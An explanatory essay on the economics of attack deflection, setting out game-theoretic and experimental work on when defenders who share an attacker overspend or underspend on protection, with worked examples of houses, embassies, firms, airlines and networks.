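# Attack deflection and overinvestment in protection when attackers can choose among targets

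## What does it mean to deflect an attack?

When a burglar can choose between two neighbouring houses, iron bars on the windows of one lower that owner's risk of a break-in and raise the neighbour's. Attack deflection is this shift of an attack from one target to another because the first is protected. If the neighbour buys bars too, the burglar again faces two similar houses, but both owners have paid for bars. Governments that face the same terrorist group have a version of this problem, as do firms that face the same computer criminals, and companies that train AI models and the countries that host their data centers.

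A target is anything the attacker could choose to attack, such as a house, an embassy or a computer network. Hardening is spending that makes an attack on a target less likely to succeed or less damaging, such as spending on window bars or a safe bolted to the bedroom floor. Criminologists usually speak of displacement, as *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) does, but displacement is a broader term than deflection. *Alarming Behavior* (Collett-Schmitt, 2008) lists six kinds of displacement, including changes of hour, method and type of crime. If a burglar fails to get through barred windows and returns to the same house with a better saw, a criminologist could record the change of method as displacement. It isn't deflection, because the neighbour is no worse off.

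### Two houses with prices attached

An example with invented figures helps explain the remaining terms. Suppose the burglar will break into exactly one of the two houses. He picks the one that looks easier and tosses a coin if they look the same. A break-in costs an owner $1,000, or $800 if the house has bars, because sawing through them leaves less time for stealing. Bars cost $300. The table shows each owner's average cost, which is the price of any bars plus the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability).

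| | First owner | Second owner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither house has bars | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Only the first house has bars | $300 | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Both houses have bars | $700 | $700 | $1,400 |

When neither owner has bars, the first faces an expected loss of $500 and buys bars for $300 to avoid it. The neighbour's expected loss then doubles from $500 to $1,000. The extra $500 is an externality, a cost or benefit to others that a party does not count when making a decision. The neighbour, now certain of a break-in, also buys bars, which reduces the neighbour's expected total cost from $1,000 to $700. Neither owner would save money by removing the bars, so this is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single party gains by changing its own choice.

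The two of them have spent $600 on bars, which cut their expected losses by $200, so their combined cost has risen from $1,000 to $1,400. The group optimum is the set of protection levels that minimises the total of all defenders' losses and spending, which in this example means no bars. Overinvestment is equilibrium spending on protection above the group optimum, so here it is the whole $600.

The price of anarchy is how many times worse the defenders' total result is in equilibrium than at the group optimum. For the two houses it is 1,400 divided by 1,000, or 1.4. A value of 1 would mean that the owners lose nothing by deciding separately. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, use this ratio to study several defenders who face one attacker. They measure the group's result as the sum of the defenders' payoffs, excluding the attacker's gains. They attribute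 overinvestment to the same externality as in the table, since a defender who protects a target better than the others do gives the attacker a reason to attack somebody else.

The example depends on the two houses having different owners. A landlord who owned both would notice that bars on one make the other a more attractive target, and would leave both windows bare. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's...*, make this point about a government that guards two sites of its own. Protecting one site still makes the other more tempting, but the government is harmed by an attack on either, so it has every reason to take this effect into account.

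The burglar's persistence matters just as much. If he instead gives up when both houses have bars, the owners pay $600 between them with bars and $1,000 without. Each owner still installs bars out of self-interest, as before, but bars on both houses are now best for the group, so the spending is no longer wasteful.

### What a precaution does, and for whom

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, explains why the result can go either way by separating several benefits that are often grouped together as "protection". The diversion effect is the fall in one defender's chance of being attacked because the attacker goes to someone else. The loss-reduction effect is the fall in damage once an attack is under way; Shavell, who writes only about theft, calls it the "theft reduction effect". The deterrence effect is the fall in the total number of attacks because attacking has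 become less rewarding everywhere.

An owner who decides alone whether to fit bars considers diversion and loss reduction. He ignores deterrence, which is right as far as his own interests go, because in a town of many houses one more set of bars makes almost no difference to whether burglary pays. Owners who decide together would ignore diversion instead, since if every house has bars, nobody's bars can send the burglar next door. They would also consider deterrence, because fitting bars to every house does make burglary less profitable.

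Loss reduction appears in both calculations, so only diversion and deterrence matter to the comparison. Owners have too strong a reason to buy visible protection when a little more of it diverts more than it deters, and too weak a reason when it deters more than it diverts. In Shavell's example, diversion is the larger effect. A household that fits bars may be almost certain to send a thief elsewhere, while bars on every house might only halve the probability of theft. He does not claim that this is the usual case, and his model allows the incentive to be too strong or too weak.

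Field and Hope (1989), in *Economics and the Market in Crime Prevention*, argue that people typically buy too little protection. They reason that displacement is rarely perfect, so each purchase brings a net benefit to society on top of what the buyer gets. This doesn't seem to follow. Suppose that bars prevent ten break-ins at one house and that six of the ten move next door. Society has four fewer break-ins and the neighbours have six more, but the owner counts all ten as a benefit. The owner's incentive to buy bars is therefore too strong, even though displacement is far from complete. Cook and MacDonald also conclude that protection that both prevents and displaces crime tends to be oversupplied, because the private benefit exceeds the social one. Field and Hope's result holds only if a purchase makes other people's houses safer on balance, which is a stronger requirement than imperfect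 displacement.

### Bars and safes

Protection diverts a burglar only if he knows about it before he chooses a house. Window bars are observable protection because he can see them from the street. A safe is hidden protection, since he finds out about it only once he is inside. It reduces what the owner loses in a break-in but doesn't make a break-in less likely, because the house looks like any other from outside. Shavell concludes that owners spend less on protection when it is hidden than when it is observable, because hidden protection gives them only one of the two private benefits.

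Hidden protection can still deter thieves. They learn from experience how common safes are in a town, even if they cannot tell which houses have them. When safes are common, thieves expect to gain less from burgling any house, including those without safes. Individual owners have no reason to count this benefit to others, so in Shavell's model they buy fewer safes than they would choose as a group. With bars, by contrast, owners may buy too many or too few.

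Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, make the same distinction between barbed wire or deadbolt locks, which may shift crime to unprotected people, and measures that criminals cannot detect in advance. Their example of an undetectable measure is Lojack, a hidden system for recovering stolen cars. Installing Lojack does not make the owner's own car less likely to be stolen, so any fall in the overall theft rate that it causes is a positive externality.

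Owners can partly choose whether their protection is observable or hidden. A burglar alarm is invisible from the street until the owner puts up a sign, and Collett-Schmitt treats an advertised alarm as observable and a silent one as hidden. Owners have a motive to advertise, because a sign diverts thieves to other targets in addition to whatever the alarm already does. But Shavell notes that a car-window sticker naming a brand of alarm works only as long as thieves believe that drivers can't get the sticker without the alarm. If anyone can get one, everyone will, and thieves can no longer use the sticker to tell which cars have alarms.

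### Theft, sabotage and what counts as a loss

The losses discussed so far fall on owners. Whether society also loses depends on what the attacker does with the target. Someone can still use a stolen television, so Shavell treats theft as a transfer between people and leaves the value of the stolen goods out of social cost. The social cost is instead the money that victims spend on precautions and the effort that thieves spend on stealing, since both could have gone into something useful.

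Preventing theft is still valuable to society. Shavell considers a precaution that lowers the probability of a $1,000 theft by 10 percentage points, which is worth $100 to the household. He argues that it is worth $100 to society too, because thieves keep stealing until the effort of one more theft is worth about as much as what they take, so each theft prevented saves roughly $1,000 of effort. The private and social benefits differ when a precaution reduces the loss from a theft instead of deterring it. A safe that leaves the burglar with $200 instead of $1,000 saves the victim $800, but the burglar gets $800 less, so society as a whole neither gains nor loses. Victims who acted together would therefore buy more protection than is best for society.

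Sabotage is different because it destroys value instead of moving it. If the intruder burns the house down, the television is lost to everyone. A sprinkler system that saves half the house therefore reduces society's loss by the full value of what it saves. The right measure is the victims' total loss plus their spending on protection, which the group optimum minimises. Shavell allows for this measure too, since counting stolen property as a social cost and ignoring the thieves' effort leads to what he calls the victims' collective goal. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, likewise argue that defence should reduce the expected damage or social loss from terrorism.

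Real thefts often fall somewhere in between, because thieves damage goods or sell them to people who value them less than the owners did. Shavell concedes that his model leaves this out. Anyone who reports overinvestment should therefore specify whose losses they count, since the same spending on safes can be right for the victims and excessive for society.

### Where the idea came from

Cook and MacDonald trace the theory of private precautions to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment, which briefly discusses how much people should spend to avoid becoming victims. Clotfelter's *Private security and the public safety* (1978) deals more directly with the conflict between neighbours. Shavell says it discusses how one victim's incentive to reduce crime may differ from that of victims as a group. In Clotfelter's analysis, precautions affect the chance of a theft but not the amount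 taken, so there is no loss-reduction effect, and he does not model the thieves' decisions explicitly. He also counts the theft itself as a social cost, so his measure is close to the one that suits sabotage.

A decade later Todd Sandler and Harvey Lapan applied the idea to governments. Mathews and Lowenberg summarise their 1988 model as a game between two governments and a terrorist group. One government's defences deflect attacks to the softer country, which must then respond with defences of its own. The result is a costly race that leaves both countries worse off than if they had held back. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, calls this a "deterrence race" in which each country overspends. The name may confuse readers of Shavell, because diversion, not deterrence, drives the race. Sandler adds that a deflected attack may hit a country's own citizens or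 property abroad, where their government has little say over security, a complication that does not arise with houses.

Shavell's 1991 article then supplied the terms "diversion" and "deterrence" and explained explicitly how thieves respond to what they can see. Hui-Wen Koo and Ivan Png's *Private Security* (1994) models security expenditures as strategic complements, meaning that if one potential victim spends more, the others will too. This result generalises the example above, in which a neighbour buys bars. Koo and Png also found that extra security is more likely to divert crime than to deter it when the property is valuable or when criminals can easily find other victims.

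The two main claims in this work are that attacks move to other targets when one target hardens, and that defenders overspend as a result. They need separate tests because attacks can move without anybody overspending. For example, a burglar may go next door if only one of two houses has bars, but go home if both do. Bars on one house would then deflect him to the other, but both owners would still be right to buy them.

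## Why would defenders spend more than protection is worth to them as a group?

The owners of the two houses could only buy bars or do without. Most defenders can choose how much protection to have, which makes the competition between them worse. An attacker who compares targets will move on for the sake of a small difference, so each defender only needs to be slightly safer than someone else. In one model, defenders can buy complete protection, and all of them end up doing so. In another, no amount of money stops every attack, and the defenders compete until their spending and losses together equal the value of everything they had to protect.

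### Ten embassies and one attacker

Lou and colleagues start with n defenders who each have one target. A defender loses v if their target is successfully attacked, and full protection costs c. Each defender chooses a coverage probability q, the chance that protection is in place when the attacker comes, and pays qc. The attacker sees every defender's q and attacks the target with the lowest q, choosing at random among ties.

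Suppose a bomber can choose among ten embassies in one city. A bombing would cost an embassy $5 million. A guard who is there every night costs $1 million and always stops the bomber, so v = 5, c = 1 and n = 10. An embassy can also hire a guard for only a fraction of nights, chosen at random, and pay that fraction of the price. The bomber knows from watching how often each embassy is guarded, but not whether a guard will be there tonight.

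Suppose that no embassy has a guard. Each then has a one in ten chance of losing $5 million, an expected loss of $500,000. If one embassy pays $10,000 for a guard on one night in a hundred, the bomber will attack one of the other nine, because they now look easier. The guarded embassy avoids its entire expected loss, even though its guard is absent on 99 nights out of 100.

The other nine defenders can make the same calculation. The table shows what happens when all ten have the same coverage and one considers adding a percentage point.

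| Coverage at every embassy | Expected cost to each embassy | Cost to one that adds a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $750,000 | $510,000 |
| 90% | $950,000 | $910,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | No more to buy |

The gain from outdoing the others shrinks as coverage rises, but it stays positive until coverage reaches 100%. If all the embassies share a coverage level q, one that raises its coverage by a small amount δ pays cδ more and avoids an expected loss of v(1 − q)/n. The embassy can make δ as small as it likes, so it can keep the added cost below the saving at any shared level below full coverage. Unequal levels don't last either, because an embassy with more coverage than the least protected one can save money by cutting back until it is only just ahead.

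Embassies stop adding coverage once they all have a guard every night, because they can't add any more. An embassy that dropped to 90% would save $100,000, but the bomber would certainly choose it and would find no guard one time in ten, for an expected loss of $500,000. Each percentage point an embassy drops saves it a hundredth of c and adds a hundredth of v to its expected loss, so full coverage everywhere is an equilibrium whenever v is at least c. Lou and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium.

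The ten embassies now spend $10 million and lose nothing to the bomber. If they had hired no guards, one of them would have lost $5 million and the rest nothing. Partial coverage would not have helped, since each extra percentage point of coverage at all ten costs $100,000 and reduces the expected loss by only $50,000. The group optimum is therefore no guards, at a cost of $5 million, and the price of anarchy is 10 divided by 5, or 2.

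The price of anarchy in this model is nc/v as long as v lies between c and nc. It would be 1 with five embassies and 20 with a hundred, because the total cost of guards rises with the number of embassies while the bomber still attacks only one. The race isn't always wasteful. If a bombing cost $20 million, hiring ten guards for $10 million in total would also be best for the group, and the embassies would do so without coordinating.

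Defenders can overspend even when each owns several targets, as Lou and colleagues show in a model that gives each defender k targets. If ten governments have three buildings each, together they spend $30 million guarding all 30 to prevent a loss of $5 million. Each government cares which of its own buildings the bomber prefers, but it can still gain by deflecting him to the 27 it does not own. The landlord could not gain this way because he owned both houses the burglar could choose.

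### When a guard costs more than the building is worth

If a bombing costs only $500,000 while the guard still costs $1 million, v is below c. Full coverage is no longer stable, because an embassy that dismisses its guard saves $1 million and loses only $500,000. Lower shared levels are unstable for the same reason as before. Since no shared level is stable, the model has no equilibrium.

Lou and colleagues instead use the nearest thing to an equilibrium, the set of choices in which the most that anyone could gain by changing is as small as possible. Every embassy then has coverage of v/c, here a guard on half of all nights, and none could gain more than $25,000 by changing. The guards cost $5 million and the expected loss is another $250,000, compared with $500,000 in expected losses with no guards at all. By this measure the price of anarchy is 10.5, far worse than when the buildings were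 valuable. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, since nothing in the model forces real embassies to settle on this set of choices.

A failed attack can also be costly, for instance if a foiled bombing closes the embassy for a month. Lou and colleagues allow for this in a more general model, and the added cost strengthens the race. Suppose a foiled attack costs $1 million and a successful one $1.5 million. A guard still costs $1 million and prevents only $500,000 of damage. If all ten embassies have guards, each pays $1.1 million on average, which covers the guard and a one in ten chance of a foiled attack. An embassy that went without a guard would draw the bomber and lose $1.5 million. So it is again an equilibrium for every embassy to have a guard, even though this costs the group $11 million in all, compared with $1.5 million if none had one.

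The general model also limits the price of anarchy in most cases. Lou and Vorobeychik, in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, describe unlimited growth with the number of defenders as a "corner" case, which arises only when a target that escapes attack costs its owner nothing. But this limit doesn't mean the group wastes less. If every embassy in the $5 million bombing example also has $1 million of unrelated costs, a hundred embassies pay $200 million in equilibrium and $105 million at the optimum. The ratio is 1.9, and it never passes 2 however many embassies join. Without the unrelated costs, the figures are $100 million and $5 million, a ratio of 20. The embassies waste $95 million either way, but the ratio is limited in the first case because the unrelated costs are part of both totals and grow with the number of embassies.

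### Protection that never stops every attack

If a guard always stops the bomber, defenders gain nothing by adding protection beyond that guard. Bachrach, Draief and Goyal's model in *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains* has no such stopping point, because protection never makes an attack impossible. An attack on a target with protection s succeeds with probability 1/(1 + s), so it always succeeds without protection, succeeds half the time at s = 1, and succeeds a quarter of the time at s = 3.

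Suppose two firms each have $1 million to lose to a hacker, and each unit of s costs $1 million. The hacker sees how well each firm is protected and attacks the less protected one. For now, an intrusion at one firm cannot spread to the other.

If both firms spend $300,000, either can add $1,000 and send the hacker to the other, so spending climbs as it did among the embassies. But no firm will pay more than $1 million to protect $1 million. As spending nears that limit, a firm does better to spend nothing and accept the loss. Its rival then needs only a token amount to stay ahead, so it cuts back. The firm that spent nothing can now overtake it cheaply and spending climbs again, so no pair of fixed budgets is stable.

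The situation can be stable if each firm chooses its level of protection at random. Neither firm can then plan to stay just ahead of the other, because it can't predict the other's level. The hacker still sees the level each firm actually chose. Bachrach and colleagues think this is realistic because security is a matter of long-term policy, while an attacker can check it quickly with standard testing software. Firms don't have to randomize deliberately for this to describe them, as long as each is unsure of the other's budget.

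The odds follow from a short calculation. Write F(s) for the probability that the other firm's protection is below s. A firm that chooses s keeps its $1 million if the other firm is weaker, which happens with probability F(s). Otherwise the hacker attacks it, and it survives with probability s/(1 + s). Its expected payoff, after paying for protection, is

F(s) + (1 − F(s)) × s/(1 + s) − s.

A firm will mix several spending levels only if they all have the same expected payoff, since it would drop any that did worse. Spending nothing yields zero, because the hacker then picks that firm and always succeeds, so every other level in the mix must also yield zero. Setting the expression to zero and multiplying by 1 + s gives F(s) = s², for s between 0 and 1. Each firm spends less than $500,000 a quarter of the time, and more than $700,000 about half the time.

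The average of this distribution is 2/3, so the two firms together spend an average of 4/3, or about $1.33 million. The hacker attacks the less protected firm, so the chance of success depends on the lower of the two protection levels, m, which has probability density 4m(1 − m²). Multiplying this density by the chance of success, 1/(1 + m), gives 4m(1 − m). The area under that curve from 0 to 1 is 2/3, so the firms' spending reduces the attack's chance of success from 1 to 2/3 on average.

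The firms started with $2 million between them. They spend $1.33 million, lose another $667,000 on average and are left with nothing. With no protection at all, the hacker would have taken $1 million from one of them and the other would have kept its own, for a joint payoff of 1. No protection is also the best they could do together, because an extra dollar of protection at both firms costs $2 and saves at most $1. (One passage of the paper puts total spending at the optimum at about 0.6, but the paper's own theorem gives zero for this case, and zero is correct.)

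Bachrach and colleagues call the price of anarchy here unbounded because they divide the best joint payoff, 1, by an equilibrium payoff of 0. Using costs instead, as for the embassies, gives $2 million divided by $1 million, or 2, for the same outcome. If each embassy counted its $5 million building as wealth, the group would keep $45 million at the optimum and $40 million in equilibrium, and the embassies' ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.1. Because the ratio depends so much on the starting point, it is safer to compare the amounts wasted.

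### More firms, spreading intrusions and a blind attacker

With more firms, the highest protection level anyone would choose is still 1, but firms tend to choose levels closer to it. A firm avoids attack if at least one other firm is weaker, so its risk depends on the weakest of the others. For the payoffs to balance, that lowest level has to follow the same s² pattern. With ten firms, the lowest of the nine other levels can follow that pattern only if each firm tends to choose a higher level than with two firms. By Bachrach and colleagues' formula, each of the ten firms spends about $940,000 on average. The attack still succeeds about 62% of the time, hardly less than with two firms.

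| | Loss with no protection | Spending in equilibrium | Expected loss in equilibrium | Total cost in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten embassies (Lou and colleagues) | $5 million | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Two firms (Bachrach and colleagues) | $1 million | $1.33 million | $0.67 million | $2 million |
| Ten firms (Bachrach and colleagues) | $1 million | $9.4 million | $0.6 million | $10 million |

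The embassies and the firms both spend too much on protection, but only the embassies have removed the risk. The firms still face most of theirs. An official who judged protection by the number of successful attacks would misjudge both cases. The official would consider the embassies' guards a great success and conclude that the firms should spend more, even though the ten firms already spend over nine times what the hacker could take.

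Contagion, the spread of a successful attack from one target to others connected with it, makes the firms spend less. Sending the hacker to a neighbour is worth less if he may come back through the neighbour's network. When a successful intrusion has an even chance of reaching the other firm, where it must still get past the defences, average spending falls from $667,000 to about $530,000. The firms are no better off, however, because their payoff in this equilibrium is still zero.

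Contagion also gives the group a reason to buy protection, since each firm's defences help the other. Bachrach and colleagues show that some protection becomes worthwhile for the group once the chance of spread exceeds one half. If every successful intrusion spreads, the two firms can spend too little, because spending nothing becomes an equilibrium even though protection of about 0.17 each would be best for them together.

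Suppose the hacker instead struck one of the two firms at random, regardless of their protection, and intrusions again could not spread. Each firm would still have an even chance of being attacked, but an extra dollar of protection would save it at most 50 cents. Neither firm would buy any, which is also best for the group. The firms therefore spent the whole $1.33 million because the hacker could choose between them and each wanted the other to be chosen.

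Defenders can overspend even when they have only a few levels of protection to choose from. In another example, Bachrach and colleagues allow only three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and let every successful attack spread. If a unit of protection costs 0.2, both defenders buy two units and end up with about 0.38 each, but they would have had 0.425 each if both had bought one. If a unit costs 0.6, buying one unit each is still best for the group. That is an equilibrium, but so is buying no protection. In this example, defenders therefore buy too much protection when it is cheap and may buy too little when it is expensive. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that where defenders overspend, the right policy is a tax on security, not the subsidy recommended in models of random attacks.

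### One certain attack

Both models assume that exactly one attack will happen whatever the defenders do, so protection cannot, in Shavell's terms, deter. As in the example of the burglar and the two houses, defenders may not be overspending if the attacker can give up. Suppose that an attempt costs the embassies' bomber the equivalent of $4 million, and that success is worth $5 million to him. He gives up once every embassy has a guard on a fifth of all nights, because his expected gain is then no more than his cost. The embassies stop adding guards at that point, having spent $2 million and prevented the bombing, and are better off than with no guards. If an attempt costs him only $1 million, he gives up only when coverage reaches 80%, and the embassies spend $8 million to avoid a $5 million loss. The conclusion that defenders overinvest is therefore strongest when attackers are hard to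 discourage.

Both models also assume that the attacker sees protection before he chooses and that the targets are equally valuable to him, so he cares only about which is easiest to attack. If one embassy mattered much more to him than the rest, he might attack it even if it had a guard.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, applies the argument to computer security when both attackers and defenders use AI. He expects firms to overspend on their own defences, since some of that spending only redirects attackers to other firms, and to underspend on pooling information about attacks, which would help everyone. But his formal model has a single defender, and he presents the claim about many defenders as a conjecture. The embassy and hacker models prove overspending only when targets are equal and an attack is certain, whereas Bono's attackers also weigh how much each target is worth.

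### People in the laboratory

*Counterterrorism strategies in the lab* (Arce, Bakshi and colleagues, 2011) tested whether real people avoid choices that benefit them individually but leave the group worse off. Pairs of people played two governments facing the same terrorists. Each round, a player could choose defence, prevention or no action. Defence earned the player 6 tokens but cost both players 4, on the reasoning that it makes the other country a more attractive target. Prevention, such as destroying a training camp, cost the player 6 tokens and earned both players 4. Defence was the best choice for a player whatever the other did, but if both chose it they ended the round with 5 tokens each, compared with 7 if neither acted and 9 if both chose prevention.

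The pairs stayed together for 20 rounds. In *The UN in the lab*, Kass, Fatas and colleagues (2014) report that 55% of players chose prevention at first and 15% chose defence. By round 20, 60% chose defence. The players then got new partners for a final round with stakes ten times as high, and 58% chose defence. Arce and colleagues conclude that people became more self-interested with experience, and that cooperation was even harder when the harm to the other player depended on chance instead of being a fixed deduction.

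Kass and colleagues then made the other player pay part of the cost of prevention. Defence remained the most profitable choice for each player, but cost sharing reduced its advantage against a partner who chose prevention. Against such a partner, switching from prevention to defence gained a player 4 tokens with no sharing and 1 token when the partner paid half. With half the cost shared, around 85% of pairs settled on mutual prevention. Smaller shares made little difference.

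These experiments show that people gradually move towards defence when it benefits them and harms others. They cannot show that attackers create such payoffs, because the experimenters built the harm into the rules instead of including an attacker. *Defense Against An Opportunistic Challenger* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2015) comes closer to the models by giving a participant the attacker's role. The challenger saw the defences of two targets, chose one and decided how much to spend on the attack. The challenger's chance of success equalled its share of the two sides' total spending at that target. The hacker model uses the same rule, but with the hacker's effort fixed. In theory, separate defenders are in an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest wins, and they spend most of the value of what they are defending. Defenders in an alliance should spend less and earn more,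 even though successful attacks become more likely.

Behaviour generally moved in the predicted directions, but challengers spent more than the theory implies, and defenders appeared to expect this and adjust. *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that defenders who allied, and so stopped competing with each other, earned more, as predicted. However, attacks on them succeeded less often, whereas the theory predicted that they would succeed more often.

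## When do defenders spend too little instead?

The embassies and firms overspent against an attacker who saw exactly how well each was protected and would strike someone however much they spent. Shavell's model relaxes both assumptions. Its thieves may see protection well, badly or not at all, and they steal less when theft is less profitable.

### One precaution, three ways of deciding

In Shavell's model, many identical households face many identical thieves. Each household spends x on protection, and a thief who gets in takes s(x). Each extra dollar of protection lowers s(x), but by less than the one before. If all households spend more, burglary becomes less profitable and the chance p of a break-in at any one house falls. But one household's spending has almost no effect on the total number of break-ins.

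A household wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending, p times s(x) plus x. It stops adding protection when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. If its protection is hidden, it cannot change its own p, so it stops when

−p(x) s′(x) = 1.

Here s′(x) is the change in the amount stolen when the household spends another dollar. It is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side a saving, called the loss-reduction effect.

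A household with observable protection can also make itself less tempting than its neighbours. Write p₁ for the change in its chance of a break-in when it alone spends another dollar. It stops when

−p₁ s(x) − p(x) s′(x) = 1.

The new first term is the diversion effect. Households that decide together stop when

−p′(x) s(x) − p(x) s′(x) = 1,

where p′(x) is the change in everyone's chance of a break-in when every household spends another dollar. The first term is now the deterrence effect, in place of diversion.

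In this model, households always spend less than the group optimum when protection is hidden. A household acting alone stops when the last dollar spent saves it a dollar through loss reduction. For the group, that dollar would also deter some attacks, so the group would keep spending. When protection is observable, the household's condition differs from the group's only in the first term, which is diversion for the household and deterrence for the group. Either term can be larger, so the household may spend too little or too much.

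To illustrate all three outcomes, suppose thieves break into 10% of houses a year and take $5,000 each time, so a household loses $500 a year on average. An upgrade would cut the amount taken from each break-in to $4,600.

| Who upgrades | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $500 | None |
| One house, and thieves cannot tell | 10% | $460 | $40 |
| One house, and thieves can barely tell | 9% | $414 | $86 |
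| One house, and thieves can easily tell | 5% | $230 | $270 |
| Every house | 8% | $368 | $132 |

If the upgrade costs $100, every house should have it, because it would save each household $132. But no household will buy it on its own if thieves cannot see it or can barely see it. If the upgrade costs $200, the households would be better off without it, yet each will buy it if thieves can easily see it. Households can therefore spend either too little or too much on protection that thieves can see.

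The strength of the diversion effect depends on how accurately thieves judge protection. Shavell suggests thinking of a thief who enters whichever house looks least protected but judges protection with some error. The diversion effect shrinks towards zero as the error grows, so that observable protection becomes effectively hidden, and it grows without limit as the error approaches zero. If thieves made no errors, the only possible equilibrium would be protection so heavy that nobody steals anything, and even that might not be an equilibrium, because a household might prefer to spend nothing. The embassies' race to full coverage is this extreme case.

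These comparisons measure harm by the victims' losses. If theft counts as a transfer instead, only the deterrence term remains, and the condition becomes −p′(x) s(x) = 1. Shavell shows that households acting alone may spend more or less than the level that satisfies this condition, even when their protection is hidden. A town could therefore have fewer safes than is best for its residents but more than is best for society.

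### Bombs in transferred bags

Breaking into one of Shavell's houses doesn't bring a burglar any closer to the next, but many real targets are connected. A defender's protection can then help others even if it doesn't change how often anyone attacks. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of two airlines deciding whether to screen checked bags. An airline that screens can catch a bomb in a bag checked in with it, but has no time to screen bags transferred from the other airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that had come from Malta by way of Frankfurt.

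In their numerical example, losing a plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. The table gives an airline's expected cost.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
| It does not screen | 200 | 280 |

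An airline saves 15 by screening if the other airline also screens, but loses 5 by screening if the other does not. Catching a bomb in its own bags is worth less in the second case because a bag transferred from the other airline might have destroyed the plane anyway. There are therefore two equilibria. In one, both airlines screen and pay 185 each. In the other, neither screens and each expects to lose 280.

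If screening costs less than 180, both airlines screen. Between 180 and 200, there are two equilibria, one in which both screen and one in which neither does. Between 200 and 280, neither airline will screen whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both did. At a cost of 250, for example, each expects to lose 280, a loss they could avoid if each spent 250.

Screening by one airline encourages the other to screen, just as bars on one house encouraged the neighbour to buy bars. But each airline's spending makes the other safer, while each householder's spending puts the neighbour at risk. So when defenders match each other's spending, that is not evidence that they are wasting money.

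Connected computers have a worse version of the airlines' problem. A bomb destroys only one plane, so a dangerous bag on one airline threatens only one other airline, but a virus can copy itself to every machine on the network. With the same probabilities as before, Kunreuther and Heal's formula implies that a computer owner would pay up to 200 for protection if all the other machines were safe, about 77 if nine others were unprotected, and only about 1 if 49 were. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the most the owner would pay falls toward zero.

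If defenders differ, investment in protection by a few of them may lead the rest to invest too. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when this happens. Persuading a few airlines is easier than persuading every airline separately, but it works only where protection is worth buying once others have it.

Defenders can also neglect protection because others already have it. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) describes a large network in which nobody has an incentive to pay for more security when the general level is high. The network ends up under-protected because each member hopes to rely on the rest.

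### What happens when the attacker picks a way in

Kunreuther and Heal hold the chance of a bomb constant, so their bomber does not seek out the airline with the worst screening. In *Network security and contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016) compare networks with and without an attacker who chooses a target. In their model, an attacker infects one member, and the infection spreads along links until it reaches immune members. Each member buys some probability of being immune.

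When the attack lands at random, members who occupy equivalent positions in a network never spend more on protection than is best for the group, and they generally spend less. Each considers the infections it avoids itself but not those it stops from spreading to others. A member's incentive to spend depends on how well others shield it, whereas its value to the group depends on how many others it shields. In less regular networks, this mismatch is greatest at what Acemoglu and colleagues call gatekeepers, members through whom an infection must pass to get from one part of the network to another. Some members of these networks may overspend to make up for neighbours who spend too little.

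The diversion effect returns when an attacker can see everyone's protection and aims to cause the most infections. In one example with two linked members, each chooses a 66% chance of immunity, though 63% would be best for the pair. This excess is small compared with the embassies' because the two members are linked, so each still has a stake in the other's safety.

Whether defenders spend too little or too much depends on how much it costs the attacker to aim precisely. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in networks where every member has the same position, members spend too little if aiming is expensive enough and can spend too much if it is cheap. When aiming is expensive, the attacker spreads his attempts almost evenly, so one member's protection diverts fewer attacks to the others. The same happens in Shavell's model when thieves cannot see protection well.

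The strength of the links also matters. *Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models people who each own one confidential document and may pass copies to their contacts. A hacker who breaks into one person's files steals every document stored there. In a large ring of people where each link passes on a given document half the time, each person holds three documents on average, their own and two that belong to others. Protecting those files saves all three documents, but the person who pays for the protection counts only the benefit to their own.

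People in this model therefore always spend too little against a random hacker. If the hacker chooses his target, they also want to divert him to someone else, but that helps only if the next victim doesn't have a copy of their document. They spend too much when they share little, because diversion is then likely to protect them. When they share a lot, a break-in anywhere exposes nearly everyone, so diversion helps little and they spend too little. De Witte and colleagues prove this for networks that look the same from every position and find the same pattern in a star, where one person links all the others.

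Similarly, in Bachrach and colleagues' analysis of hackers and firms, spending fell as intrusions spread more easily. Lou and colleagues also considered how many owners share the targets. They simulated networks of 64 targets, divided among one to 64 defenders, and varied the chance that damage would spread along each link. When that chance was low, dividing the network among more defenders led to overinvestment, and the results were worst when every target had its own defender.

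When links between targets were strong, defenders mostly spent too little, and the shortfall was largest with an intermediate number of defenders. Spending came close to the group optimum when every target had its own defender, probably because two errors offset each other. A defender who owns several connected targets gains little by diverting the attacker to a nearby one, so the temptation to rely on others dominates. An owner of just one target still wants the attacker to go elsewhere, which pushes spending back up. Relying on this balance in practice would be risky because separate owners have no incentive to achieve it.

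Lou and colleagues also ran the model on pieces of three real power networks. Overinvestment dominated there even with fairly strong links, but only when many separate defenders owned the parts. They approximated these equilibria by computer search, so the results are tendencies rather than proven rules. Still, they show that a network's shape can matter as much as the strength of its links, so connected targets in a power grid are not always under-protected.

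### Attackers who stop when it no longer pays

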